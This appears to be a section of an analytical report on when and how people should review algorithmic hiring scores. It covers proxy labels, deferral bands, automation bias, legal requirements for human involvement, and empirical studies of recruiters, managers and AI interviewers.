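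Markers may also disagree with their own hurried decisions. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnoses when its designers want her reflective judgement. The board could have markers regrade some essays with plenty of time, and use those grades to check both the program and the ordinary markers.

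Employers have the same problem when the label is a decision by their own staff. For example, *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) measures candidates' quality by how often the firm eventually hired them.

### Estimating the error rates

The correction needs values for α and β. The most direct way to get them is to have experienced managers thoroughly assess some past hires, including people who have left, and compare the assessments with retention. This is expensive, and the managers' judgement is still a proxy, though a better one than retention.

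Guerdan and colleagues show how to estimate the error rates from partial knowledge, which they call anchors. Suppose the firm is sure that applicants in one identifiable group are never suitable. Their chance of staying is α, so if their retention score is 0.2, α is 0.2. If the firm also knows from another source that 40% of all applicants are suitable, and the average retention score is 0.48, then 0.48 = 0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − α − β). This makes 1 − α − β equal to 0.7, so β is 0.1. A group whose members are certain to be suitable would also serve as an anchor, since their retention score would be 1 − β.

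Such certainties are rare in hiring, and estimates can be poor even when the anchors are right. Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the anchors held exactly. The table shows the percentage of target outcomes each model predicted correctly after training on 60,000 cases. A model trained on the target outcome itself predicted about 77% correctly.

| False positive and false negative rates | No correction for label errors | Correction with estimated rates | Correction with true rates |
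|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 40% | 51.4 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| 10% and 30% | 68.2 | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| 20% and 20% | 75.1 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| 30% and 10% | 67.8 | 68.4 | 74.3 |
| 40% and 0% | 61.9 | 64.6 | 75.0 |

With estimated error rates, the correction helped a great deal in one case and did harm in two. It did the most harm when the two rates were equal, because equal rates don't move a cutoff of 0.5, so no correction was needed. The logistics firm's cutoffs are not at 0.5, so they would need correcting even if its error rates were equal. With both rates at 20%, its band in retention scores would be 0.37 to 0.545.

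A firm that doesn't know the exact rates can still find out which decisions depend on them. Suppose 90% of suitable people stay, but the share of unsuitable people who stay could be anything from 10% to 30%. The correct band for deferral is 0.327–0.56 if that share is 10% and 0.47–0.645 if it is 30%. Whatever the true share within that range, the firm should defer applicants between 0.47 and 0.56, reject those below 0.327 and advance those above 0.645. More research on the error rate is useful only for deciding about applicants at 0.327–0.47 or 0.56–0.645.

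### Combining several measures

Two imperfect measures can be better than one. Suppose managers give good ratings to 80% of suitable supervisors and 30% of unsuitable ones. If a hire with an initial 40% chance of being suitable stays a year, that chance rises to 75%. If he also has a good rating, it rises to 89%.

This calculation assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Latent class analysis, which estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement between several measures, normally makes the same assumption. But a manager who likes an unsuitable supervisor may both rate him highly and keep him on. If everyone who stays gets a good rating, the rating adds no information and the chance remains 75%. The firm should therefore prefer measures from different sources, such as crew turnover and stock losses, to several opinions from one manager.

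Extra measures also help check the proxy. *Ground(less) Truth* suggests training a program on one proxy and testing it on others that experts consider relevant. If a program trained on retention can't predict ratings or crew turnover, the firm has reason to doubt that retention measures good work. If the program can predict them, that is weaker evidence in retention's favor, because all the measures could miss the same part of good work.

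### Learning from experts who agree

The experts' own past decisions are another source of evidence about the target. In their 2021 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues extend their earlier idea of trusting experts on cases they almost always reject. The new method also uses cases the experts almost always accept, and it works where only one expert saw each case:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions.
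2. Select the cases where it predicts one decision with at least, say, 95% probability.
3. Remove cases where the prediction depends on only one or a few experts, by testing how it would change if each expert's decisions carried slightly more weight.
4. Use the experts' decision as the label for the remaining selected cases, and the recorded outcome for all others.

If recruiters almost never approved applicants whose last employer fired them for bullying, the program would learn to reject those applicants, even if many of them would have stayed a year.

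De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on 46,544 calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's program predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The staff who take the calls want to identify any child at risk, including one whose family needs help but can stay together.

A model trained on removals was poor at prioritising cases where a social worker later confirmed the allegations or offered the family services. A model trained on the staff's decisions did much better on those cases but worse on removals. Training on the combined labels considerably improved results for confirmed allegations and services while maintaining performance on removals. The learning-to-defer method of Madras and colleagues did about as well on removals but significantly worse on the other two outcomes, which were not part of its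 training objective. These comparisons include only calls the staff chose to investigate, so they provide no evidence about children in the cases the staff dismissed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a version that defers the cases on which experts agree. An employer would usually find this wasteful. If recruiters reject 95% of applicants in some recognisable group, the employer would pay £5 a file for decisions the program can already predict.

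De-Arteaga and colleagues used simulations of emergency-room triage to test what happens when experts share a bias. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, a model trained on recorded outcomes alone scored 0.795. When all the simulated experts wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, a model trained on the combined labels still scored slightly higher, at 0.807, because the experts weren't consistent enough for the method to copy their bias. When every expert turned away every woman, the score fell to 0.602.

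Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, explains how inconsistency in biased recruiters' decisions can be helpful. When the recruiters sometimes make exceptions, they create something like an experiment, and a program can learn from how the exceptions turn out.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the expert labels change the gap between two groups' selection rates, and treating a large change as a warning sign. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap between men and women changed by 59 percentage points. But it also changed by 10 to 21 points in simulations where the method did no harm, and in the healthcare case a change would be welcome, since costs understate Black patients' needs. A large change is therefore a reason to investigate why the experts agree. The logistics firm could do that by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants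 from a group its recruiters always reject.

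## How to check that reviewers really decide

In the worked example, reviewing a case with a score of 0.4 gains the logistics firm £12 before subtracting the recruiter's pay. This gain depends on the recruiter reading the file, learning something not reflected in the score, and wanting the same result as the firm. If she glances at the score and agrees with it, the firm pays £5 for a review that doesn't change the decision.

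### What inattention costs

Suppose the recruiter reads 60% of the deferred files properly and copies the program's decision on the rest, but the firm pays for fifteen minutes a file either way. Each review gains 60% as much on average, so the deferral band shrinks from 0.283–0.575 to about 0.34–0.49. For the reviews to cover their cost, she has to properly read at least 42% of the files at a score of 0.4 and at least 83% at a score of 0.3.

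Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine without checking it automation bias. As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), it leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

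A reviewer may also have a sensible reason not to read an application. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a reviewer who can always find the right answer by reading, but the effort lowers her payoff by C, where being right is worth 1. She reads only if the machine's output puts the applicant's chance of being good between C and 1 − C, and otherwise copies the machine. A more accurate machine gives more extreme probabilities, so she reads less, and the final decisions can get worse. This result depends partly on the assumption that a reviewer who reads is never wrong, which Dell'Acqua makes to keep the mathematics simple.

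The model gives some reason for optimism about deferral, because deferred cases are usually the uncertain ones, which a reviewer has most reason to read. The chemical store is an exception. Its band ran from 0.64 to 0.91 because appointing an unsuitable supervisor there is so harmful. If C is 0.15, the recruiter approves everyone above 0.85 without reading their files, including the applicants at 0.9 whom the firm was paying her to check.

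### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job. They had to pick out the applicants with enough mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested each person's mathematics, so the recruiters' answers could be checked. Some recruiters worked alone. The others saw recommendations from a program that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and were told roughly how accurate it was. The results below cover the last 32 applications for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, and are adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.

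| | No program | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect programs followed it more and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the one-percentage-point difference in correct decisions could easily be (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point measure that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, those with the worse program scored 0.21 points higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

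So the experiment is good evidence that people put in less time when they think the program is better, but weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. Recruiters were told in the instructions that one program had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have affected them as much as the percentages did.

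Collins points out a bigger loss, which is that recruiters with the 85% program were right only 74% of the time, though they would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied it. Even those who knew that their program was almost never wrong departed from it in 15% of cases. For this task, an employer shouldn't have paid for a review of every application. According to the instructions, the imperfect programs made their mistakes on close calls. A deferral rule would have sent the recruiters only those, but the experiment didn't try one.

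### What people add on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found that people working with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

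The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments and extract the results, and people check small samples of the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used it to collect 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

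The first of those figures can mislead an institution. An employer whose recruiters improve by half a standard deviation with AI may conclude that it needs both the recruiters and the program, when the program might do better alone. The net value of review depends on how recruiters using the program compare with the program alone. Only a small share of the experiments made this second comparison, and those experiments may not be typical.

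These averages also combine very different tasks, most of which provide little evidence about a rule that picks out the cases where a reviewer has an advantage. But Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. They describe this finding as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

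### How call workers caught wrong scores

People can catch a machine's mistakes under the right conditions. Staff at Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline use a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding which reports to investigate. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a technical fault fed the program wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a record. As a result, staff saw some wrong scores, and the county could later calculate the correct ones.

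De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident to study 11,802 reports. If staff had followed the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same score at the same rate, whether or not the score was correct. But among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the others. Social workers offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second, so the staff seem to have chosen well.

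Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. For the top scores, the county's rules strongly encouraged an investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. Staff investigated 66% of all the reports flagged under this rule, but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The staff used the program's score but didn't depend on it. Before the program arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the top flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

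De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons. The staff heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had the correct information even when the program didn't. They had also learned to do the job before the score was introduced. An employer can't assume that either is true of its recruiters. A recruiter who sees only the application form has no way to notice that the program misread it, and one who joined last year may never have judged an applicant without a score.

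The study is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and the errors were not randomly assigned. It also treats the program's corrected score as the standard, though that score is only a prediction.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer can read every file carefully and still add nothing if she misjudges how her evidence relates to the score. The most common mistake is probably correlation neglect, which means counting the same evidence twice, as in the earlier example of the doctor who has a test result and an AI diagnosis based on it.

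Suppose 20% of applicants are suitable, so the odds are 1 to 4. Long experience multiplies an applicant's odds by 4, which makes them even, so the program gives an experienced applicant a 0.5 chance of being suitable. The recruiter sees the 0.5, notices his long experience on the form, and multiplies the odds by 4 again. She now thinks his chance is 0.8. Then she reads his discouraging covering letter. It should lower his chance from 0.5 to 0.22, and the firm should reject him. Because she started from 0.8, she ends at 0.53 and advances him.

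If she makes this mistake with every such applicant, she will advance them all, whatever their letters contain. At a score of 0.5, her review should gain £8 before subtracting her pay, but it gains nothing, even though she noticed everything relevant in the file.

How much harm this does depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Amin and colleagues work out three cases:

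- With little overlap, AI advice helps even a person who double-counts.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold the advice until the AI improves.
- With a lot of overlap, either the person or the AI should decide alone, because the advice never helps enough to make up for the double-counting.

This result is theoretical, and an employer would have trouble measuring the overlap exactly, but it could estimate it roughly by listing what the program uses and what the recruiter sees. If both lists consist mainly of the form, the employer should hide the score from the recruiter, or give her only the covering letter and let a formula combine her opinion with the score. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, hiding the score on deferred cases barely worsened the results.

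### When the reviewer wants something else

Now suppose the recruiter reads carefully and combines the evidence correctly, but is more cautious than the firm. The firm wants to advance anyone with more than a 0.4 chance of being suitable. She gets the blame for bad interviews and no credit for good ones, so she advances an applicant only if his chance is above 0.55.

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, calls the range between the two cutoffs the disagreement interval. Here it runs from 0.4 to 0.55. Xu considers a reviewer who can find one of two things, good news or bad news, and proves that deferring the case helps the institution if and only if

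chance after bad news < both cutoffs < chance after good news.

The reviewer has to make two different decisions, one for each finding, and the institution has to agree with both. If both findings lead her to the same decision, the institution could have made it without her. If one finding puts the applicant inside the interval, she will make a decision that the institution would have reversed.

The table applies this to the recruiter who recognises 80% of suitable applicants and 70% of unsuitable ones. Her yes or no is no longer the final decision, as it was earlier, but only her finding from the file, which she combines with the score before she decides.

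| Score | Chance after good news | Chance after bad news | What she does | Gain before her pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.11 | Rejects either way | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 | Follows the news | £12 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.46 | Follows the news | −£2 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.62 | Advances either way | 0 |

Good news raises the chance of an applicant who scores 0.3 to 0.53, which is above the firm's cutoff but below the reviewer's cutoff of 0.55. The lower edge of the deferral band therefore rises from 0.283 to about 0.314, where good news takes an applicant just past the reviewer's cutoff. The upper edge stays at 0.575 because bad news still takes anyone in the band below both cutoffs.

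At a score of 0.75, the firm should advance the applicant without a review. If it has to defer the case anyway, the recruiter rejects him after bad news, even though his chance is still 0.46 and the firm would want to interview him. These rejections lose the firm an average of £2 for each applicant at this score, or £7 including the recruiter's £5 pay. If she shared the firm's cutoff, she would advance him and the firm would lose only her pay.

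Xu also shows that a better-informed reviewer can do more harm. Suppose an applicant has a 0.75 chance of being suitable. A poor recruiter, who recognises 60% of suitable applicants and 60% of unsuitable ones, does no damage because even a negative assessment lowers that chance only to 0.67, so she advances everyone. The usual recruiter learns enough to reject people the firm wants. A recruiter who recognises 95% of suitable applicants and 90% of unsuitable ones gains the firm £6.75, because her negative assessment lowers the chance to 0.14 and the firm agrees with the rejection. This problem arises only if the firm has to defer, since a firm that can choose never loses from having a better-informed recruiter available.

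Compulsory review is risky even with competent staff. Xu proves that deferring is worse than deciding immediately for at least one score, unless the reviewer uses exactly the same cutoff as the institution or can sometimes be certain.

Institutions may create some of this disagreement. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) discusses employment offices where senior officials choose a program to serve social goals and caseworkers make the final decisions. Even a caseworker who could perfectly predict which people would find jobs might allocate training places badly if no one told her which groups the officials hoped to help. The logistics firm can at least tell its recruiter that a missed supervisor costs £60 and a wasted interview £40, and stop blaming her for the wasted interviews that are unavoidable given this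 trade-off.

### What the law requires

An institution may have to involve a person even when a review isn't worthwhile. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws and guidance documents from around the world on human oversight. Twenty restrict or regulate decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that people must have discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

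The most influential rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The UK has amended its version, and under the new Article 22A a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that the person involved must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring program doesn't count, because that happens long before anyone applies.

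UK employers may either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or automate decisions with the safeguards in Article 22C. A deferral rule automates some decisions. When the logistics firm's program rejects 650 applicants who score below 0.3, those decisions are solely automated, so the safeguards apply however carefully the recruiter reads the 200 files in the middle. To avoid solely automated decisions, she would also have to read the other 800 files. That would take 200 hours and cost £4,000, and reading most of them couldn't change the firm's decision.

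The EU AI Act adds a duty for high-risk systems. Xu quotes the original proposal for Article 14, under which people must be able to oversee such systems effectively, and reads it as a duty to send every case to a person. That reading seems too strong, since someone can oversee a system without deciding each case. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

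### When human involvement exists only on paper

The ICO's evidence suggested that hiring managers with many applications often didn't look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, or just confirmed the rejections. Yet most of the employers the regulator dealt with said that their software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a program labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all. He reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

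This manager also spends his time on the wrong files. If green means a score well above the cutoff and red a score well below it, the amber files are the most likely to be worth reading, but he reads only some of them. If the employer openly automated the red and green decisions, with the legal safeguards, he could use the time saved to read every amber file.

The ICO doesn't report how many employers had this problem. It cites a background-checking company's survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff, 37% of whom said they automated rejections entirely.

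### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Green argues that these rules fail even when employers obey them, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as they should have. US judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants, and some studies find that these decisions are harsher on Black defendants. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. It is also odd to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

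Green also thinks that a rule requiring human oversight encourages people to blame the staff who use a system, because it lets an agency adopt a bad system and hold its most junior staff responsible for the results. For example, after Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it.

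The Allegheny County study is the best evidence in favor of human review, and Green acknowledges it as an exception. It shows that people can correct a program if they have their own source of information. The 2024 meta-analysis also found that people and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people were the stronger of the two. Human review therefore helps in some cases, but a law that requires it everywhere will often require it where it doesn't help. Such a law may still be justified for reasons other than accuracy, such as treating applicants with respect, which this evidence doesn't address.

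Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that their form of human oversight works and then get public approval. A private employer has no such duty, but it can test its own reviewers in the same way.

### Override rates and time per case

The easiest check is to measure how often the reviewer overrides the program. Some regulators' guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that the program is making the decisions. But an employer needs an expected rate for comparison. If the recruiter in the worked example follows what she finds in the files, she should reverse the decision the program would have made in 41% to 50% of the cases in the deferral band. If she reverses 5%, she is almost certainly copying the score.

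A normal override rate doesn't prove that a reviewer has good judgment, since she could reach the same rate by overriding at random. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters given the 75%-accurate program departed from it almost half the time, yet were no more accurate than if they had copied it. The firm should therefore check how her overrides turn out. Of the applicants scored 0.3 whom she approves, 53% should prove suitable at interview. If only 30% do, her choices are no better than random.

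Time per case has a similar weakness. If a file takes fifteen minutes to read and the log shows forty seconds, the reviewer hasn't read it. But she may also have read it badly, or done something else, when the log shows the full fifteen minutes. Comparing times at different scores is more informative. A recruiter who spends twelve minutes on applicants at 0.5 and two on those at 0.3 has probably relied on the score to decide about the second group.

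### Planted errors

A firm can test its reviewers by deliberately showing them some false scores, as the fault in Allegheny County did by accident. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would be unethical to do this with live reports of child abuse. Giving a false score to a current applicant would also be wrong, so the firm should use closed files that the recruiter hasn't seen, and tell its staff that it sometimes does this.

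The choice of false scores matters because a good reviewer should give some weight to the score. In the worked example, her findings should determine the decision at any score between 0.2 and 0.7. The firm can therefore take 200 closed files from the deferral band, randomly label half of them 0.3 and half 0.6, and compare her approval rates. If she decides by what is in the files, she will approve about the same share of each half. If she approves 40% of the files marked 0.3 and 75% of those marked 0.6, many of her decisions depend on the score. With 100 files in each half, the firm can measure the difference to within about 14 percentage points.

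### Recording a decision before the score

The firm can also have the recruiter record her decision before she sees the score. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of an algorithm's advice. This step also gives the firm a record of her decisions without the score's influence, which it needs to estimate what her reviews add. Suppose her first decision differs from the program's on 45 of 100 files, and she changes her mind on 40 of those after seeing the score. The firm should then find out whether her first decisions were better and, if they were, stop showing her the score.

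None of these checks shows whether the recruiter shares the firm's priorities. A cautious recruiter and one who finds more evidence against applicants in their files may reject the same people, and Xu notes that it is hard to separate a reviewer's bias from her private information using only her decisions. The firm can ask her to record, next to each decision, her estimate of the chance that the applicant is suitable. If she keeps rejecting applicants she puts at 0.5, her cutoff is too high. If half the applicants she puts at 0.3 turn out to be suitable, her cutoff may be fine, but she needs feedback on her estimates.

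## What the evidence from hiring shows

### Managers who overrode a job test

At 15 firms that tested job applicants, managers who overrode the test results more often tended to hire people who left sooner. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied nearly 266,000 hires at these firms, all for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-center work. The test was an online questionnaire that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred, so the test decided no cases by itself and coverage was zero.

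The test itself was useful. The firms introduced it at different times in different places, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than workers hired without it. That mattered to the firms because half of all workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each of 445 managers went against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. A manager's exception rate is

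number of exceptions ÷ largest number possible with those applicants and jobs.

Suppose a manager has ten green and ten yellow applicants for four jobs, and hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow hire counts as seven exceptions, one for each green applicant passed over. The most she could have made is 40, by hiring four yellows and no greens, so her exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

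When a manager's rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher, her hires stayed 6–7% less time. This compares managers at the same location and holds after adjusting for the number and ratings of their applicants.

A manager might make more exceptions because the green applicants she happens to see are weak. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work later. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. If the managers had known something the test missed, the people they hired first should have stayed longer.

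### Did the managers have other goals?

One objection is that managers may have been looking for something other than long tenure, such as fast workers who soon move on. This would be omitted payoff bias, and the problem with using retention as a proxy would apply here too.

Hoffman and colleagues could partly test this because six of the firms recorded output per hour, such as calls handled or tests graded, for 62,427 workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and the data rule out a gain in speed of more than about 1% for each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate. So speed doesn't explain the exceptions, though the managers could still have cared about something neither measure captures, such as how workers treated customers.

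The study has other limits. The researchers couldn't see job offers, so they may have counted it as an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had turned down the job. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The managers also didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Recruiters who hear how their hires perform might do better.

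The study is good evidence that letting managers override a useful score without limit can lead to worse hires. It doesn't show that every override was wrong, since a manager who makes few exceptions may have good reasons for them. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting exceptions, especially for managers who make many. The study didn't test such a limit, which lets managers choose which scores to override, or a deferral band, which lets the firm choose which cases managers decide.

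### Interviewing people in order to learn

When a firm interviews an unusual applicant, it learns about similar future applicants as well as about him. So far, this report has counted only the gain on the case under review in the net value of a review. Li and colleagues built the value of this learning into a screening algorithm and tested it on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

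The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the basis of their forms, and only one in ten of the people they chose to interview was eventually hired. The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. The first picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The second added a bonus for applicants unlike those the company already knew about:

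score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of an applicant's recorded characteristics, x̄ is the average, and V adds up how much past cases differ from that average. The bonus is large for an applicant who is unusual in ways that few past cases were. The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, so the algorithm ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances.

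When there is only one characteristic, B is the applicant's distance from the average divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances in the past data. Suppose the logistics firm has interviewed 2,000 people, of whom 100 had worked in hotels. A hotel worker's bonus is about 0.19 and anyone else's is 0.01. A hotel worker with a predicted chance of 0.30 scores 0.49 and ranks above an applicant with no hotel experience and a predicted chance of 0.40, who scores 0.41. After 300 more interviews with hotel workers, their bonus falls to about 0.09. If those interviews haven't raised the prediction for hotel workers, the other applicant ranks higher.

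The table compares the people each method would have chosen to interview.

| Who chooses | Estimated share hired after interview | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without the bonus | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with the bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. Compared with the recruiters, the one without the bonus would have interviewed less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants, and the one with the bonus would have interviewed more than twice as many. A version of the second algorithm that ignored race, ethnicity and gender also chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

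The figures for the algorithms are estimates because of selective labels. Li and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the interviewed applicants, which assumes that recruiters saw nothing important that was missing from the data. This assumption is more believable here than in most firms, because the recruiters never met the applicants and generally didn't see covering letters. They also found that people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the strict recruiters don't seem to have been spotting talent that the data missed.

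This also plausibly explains why the recruiters added so little, since they read much the same information as the algorithm and had nothing of their own to contribute.

The test has two other weaknesses. The researchers judged candidates' quality by the company's own hiring decisions, although limited data on job ratings and promotions suggested the same result. And because they used old records, the algorithms could learn only from people the recruiters had interviewed. For example, if an algorithm selected 50 theater graduates and the company had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five.

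### Why judging each case separately undervalues some reviews

Suppose 200 hotel workers apply to the logistics firm. The firm has few records of hotel workers and thinks there is a 30% chance that 60% of them are suitable and a 70% chance that only 10% are. The expected share is 25%, so the program gives each applicant a score of 0.25. That is below the deferral band, and reviewing an applicant would lose the firm £2 on average. If the firm judges each case separately, it rejects all 200 without human review.

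Suppose the recruiter reads 20 of the files anyway and the firm interviews everyone she approves. The interviews will turn up about ten suitable people if 60% of hotel workers are suitable, but only one or two if 10% are, so the firm will almost certainly be able to tell which is true.

If the higher figure is right, the firm should advance the other 180 without review and gain £20 on each. If the lower figure is right, it rejects them, as it would have done anyway. The 20 reviews lose £40 on average, but the expected gain on the other 180 applicants is about £1,000. The full calculation is therefore

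net value of review = expected gain on this case + expected gain on later cases − cost of the review.

Reviewing an application improves later decisions most when the firm has seen few similar applicants. If an applicant scores 0.4 because thousands of similar people had mixed results, reviewing his file may change the decision about him, but the firm learns almost nothing about anyone else. The gain also depends on how many similar people will apply. A firm that expects no more hotel workers to apply has no reason to pay to learn about them.

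The bonus formula only roughly approximates this calculation. It leaves out how many similar applicants will follow and how serious a mistake would be. Over the 16-month test, the algorithm with the bonus had a lower hiring rate than the one without it, 27% against 32%. In theory, exploring gives better results in the long run, but the test was too short to show that it would at this company.

### When AI conducts the interview

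In two recent sets of experiments, AI interviewed applicants and people still decided whom to hire. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and test scores and made the hiring decision.

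In the August 2025 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel found that 9.73% of job applicants with an AI interviewer received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those with a human interviewer, an increase of 12%. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, reports that their main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that went directly to a human or an AI interviewer. The number of applicants who started work was 18% higher with an AI interviewer, and the number who stayed at least a month was 17% higher. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive.

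Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants interviewed by an AI, more likely because the AI collected better information than because the recruiters were more generous to applicants they hadn't interviewed themselves. The AI's interviews covered more of the required topics and were more consistent. If the recruiters had simply lowered their standards, more of the new hires should have dropped out. Instead, among people who accepted an offer, those with an AI interviewer were 6% more likely to start work and 6% more likely to be there a month later.

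Better information can make a review more valuable, but it can also make the review slower. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human ones. For the logistics firm, doubling the time per review would shrink the deferral band to less than a third of its width, unless the recruiter learned more from each review.

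About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. An employer that uses AI interviews should pass these applicants to a human interviewer, because neither problem is evidence that someone would be bad at the job.

### What an AI interview report adds

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two experiments with junior technical jobs at micro1, a recruitment platform. In both, recruiters drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had seen the AI's reports.

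The first experiment had 4,323 applicants, of whom 1,108 completed an AI interview. All recruiters saw each candidate's résumé and a résumé score, and some also saw the AI's report on the candidate. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The two groups of recruiters chose from similar candidates, so the comparison directly tests whether new information improves decisions.

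The second experiment put the AI interview into an ordinary hiring process with 34,493 applicants. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher among finalists from the group asked to take the AI interview. The estimates from both experiments are imprecise, with likely ranges of roughly 1 to 34 points in the first and −3 to 43 in the second. The second range includes zero, so that result could be due to chance.

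The report probably helped because it tested people's claims. In the second experiment, about 21% of people who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no ability. In a separate analysis of past candidates, the report improved predictions most for junior applicants, whose résumés contain the least information. A firm with many inexperienced applicants may therefore gain more from collecting better evidence than from having someone reread the same forms.

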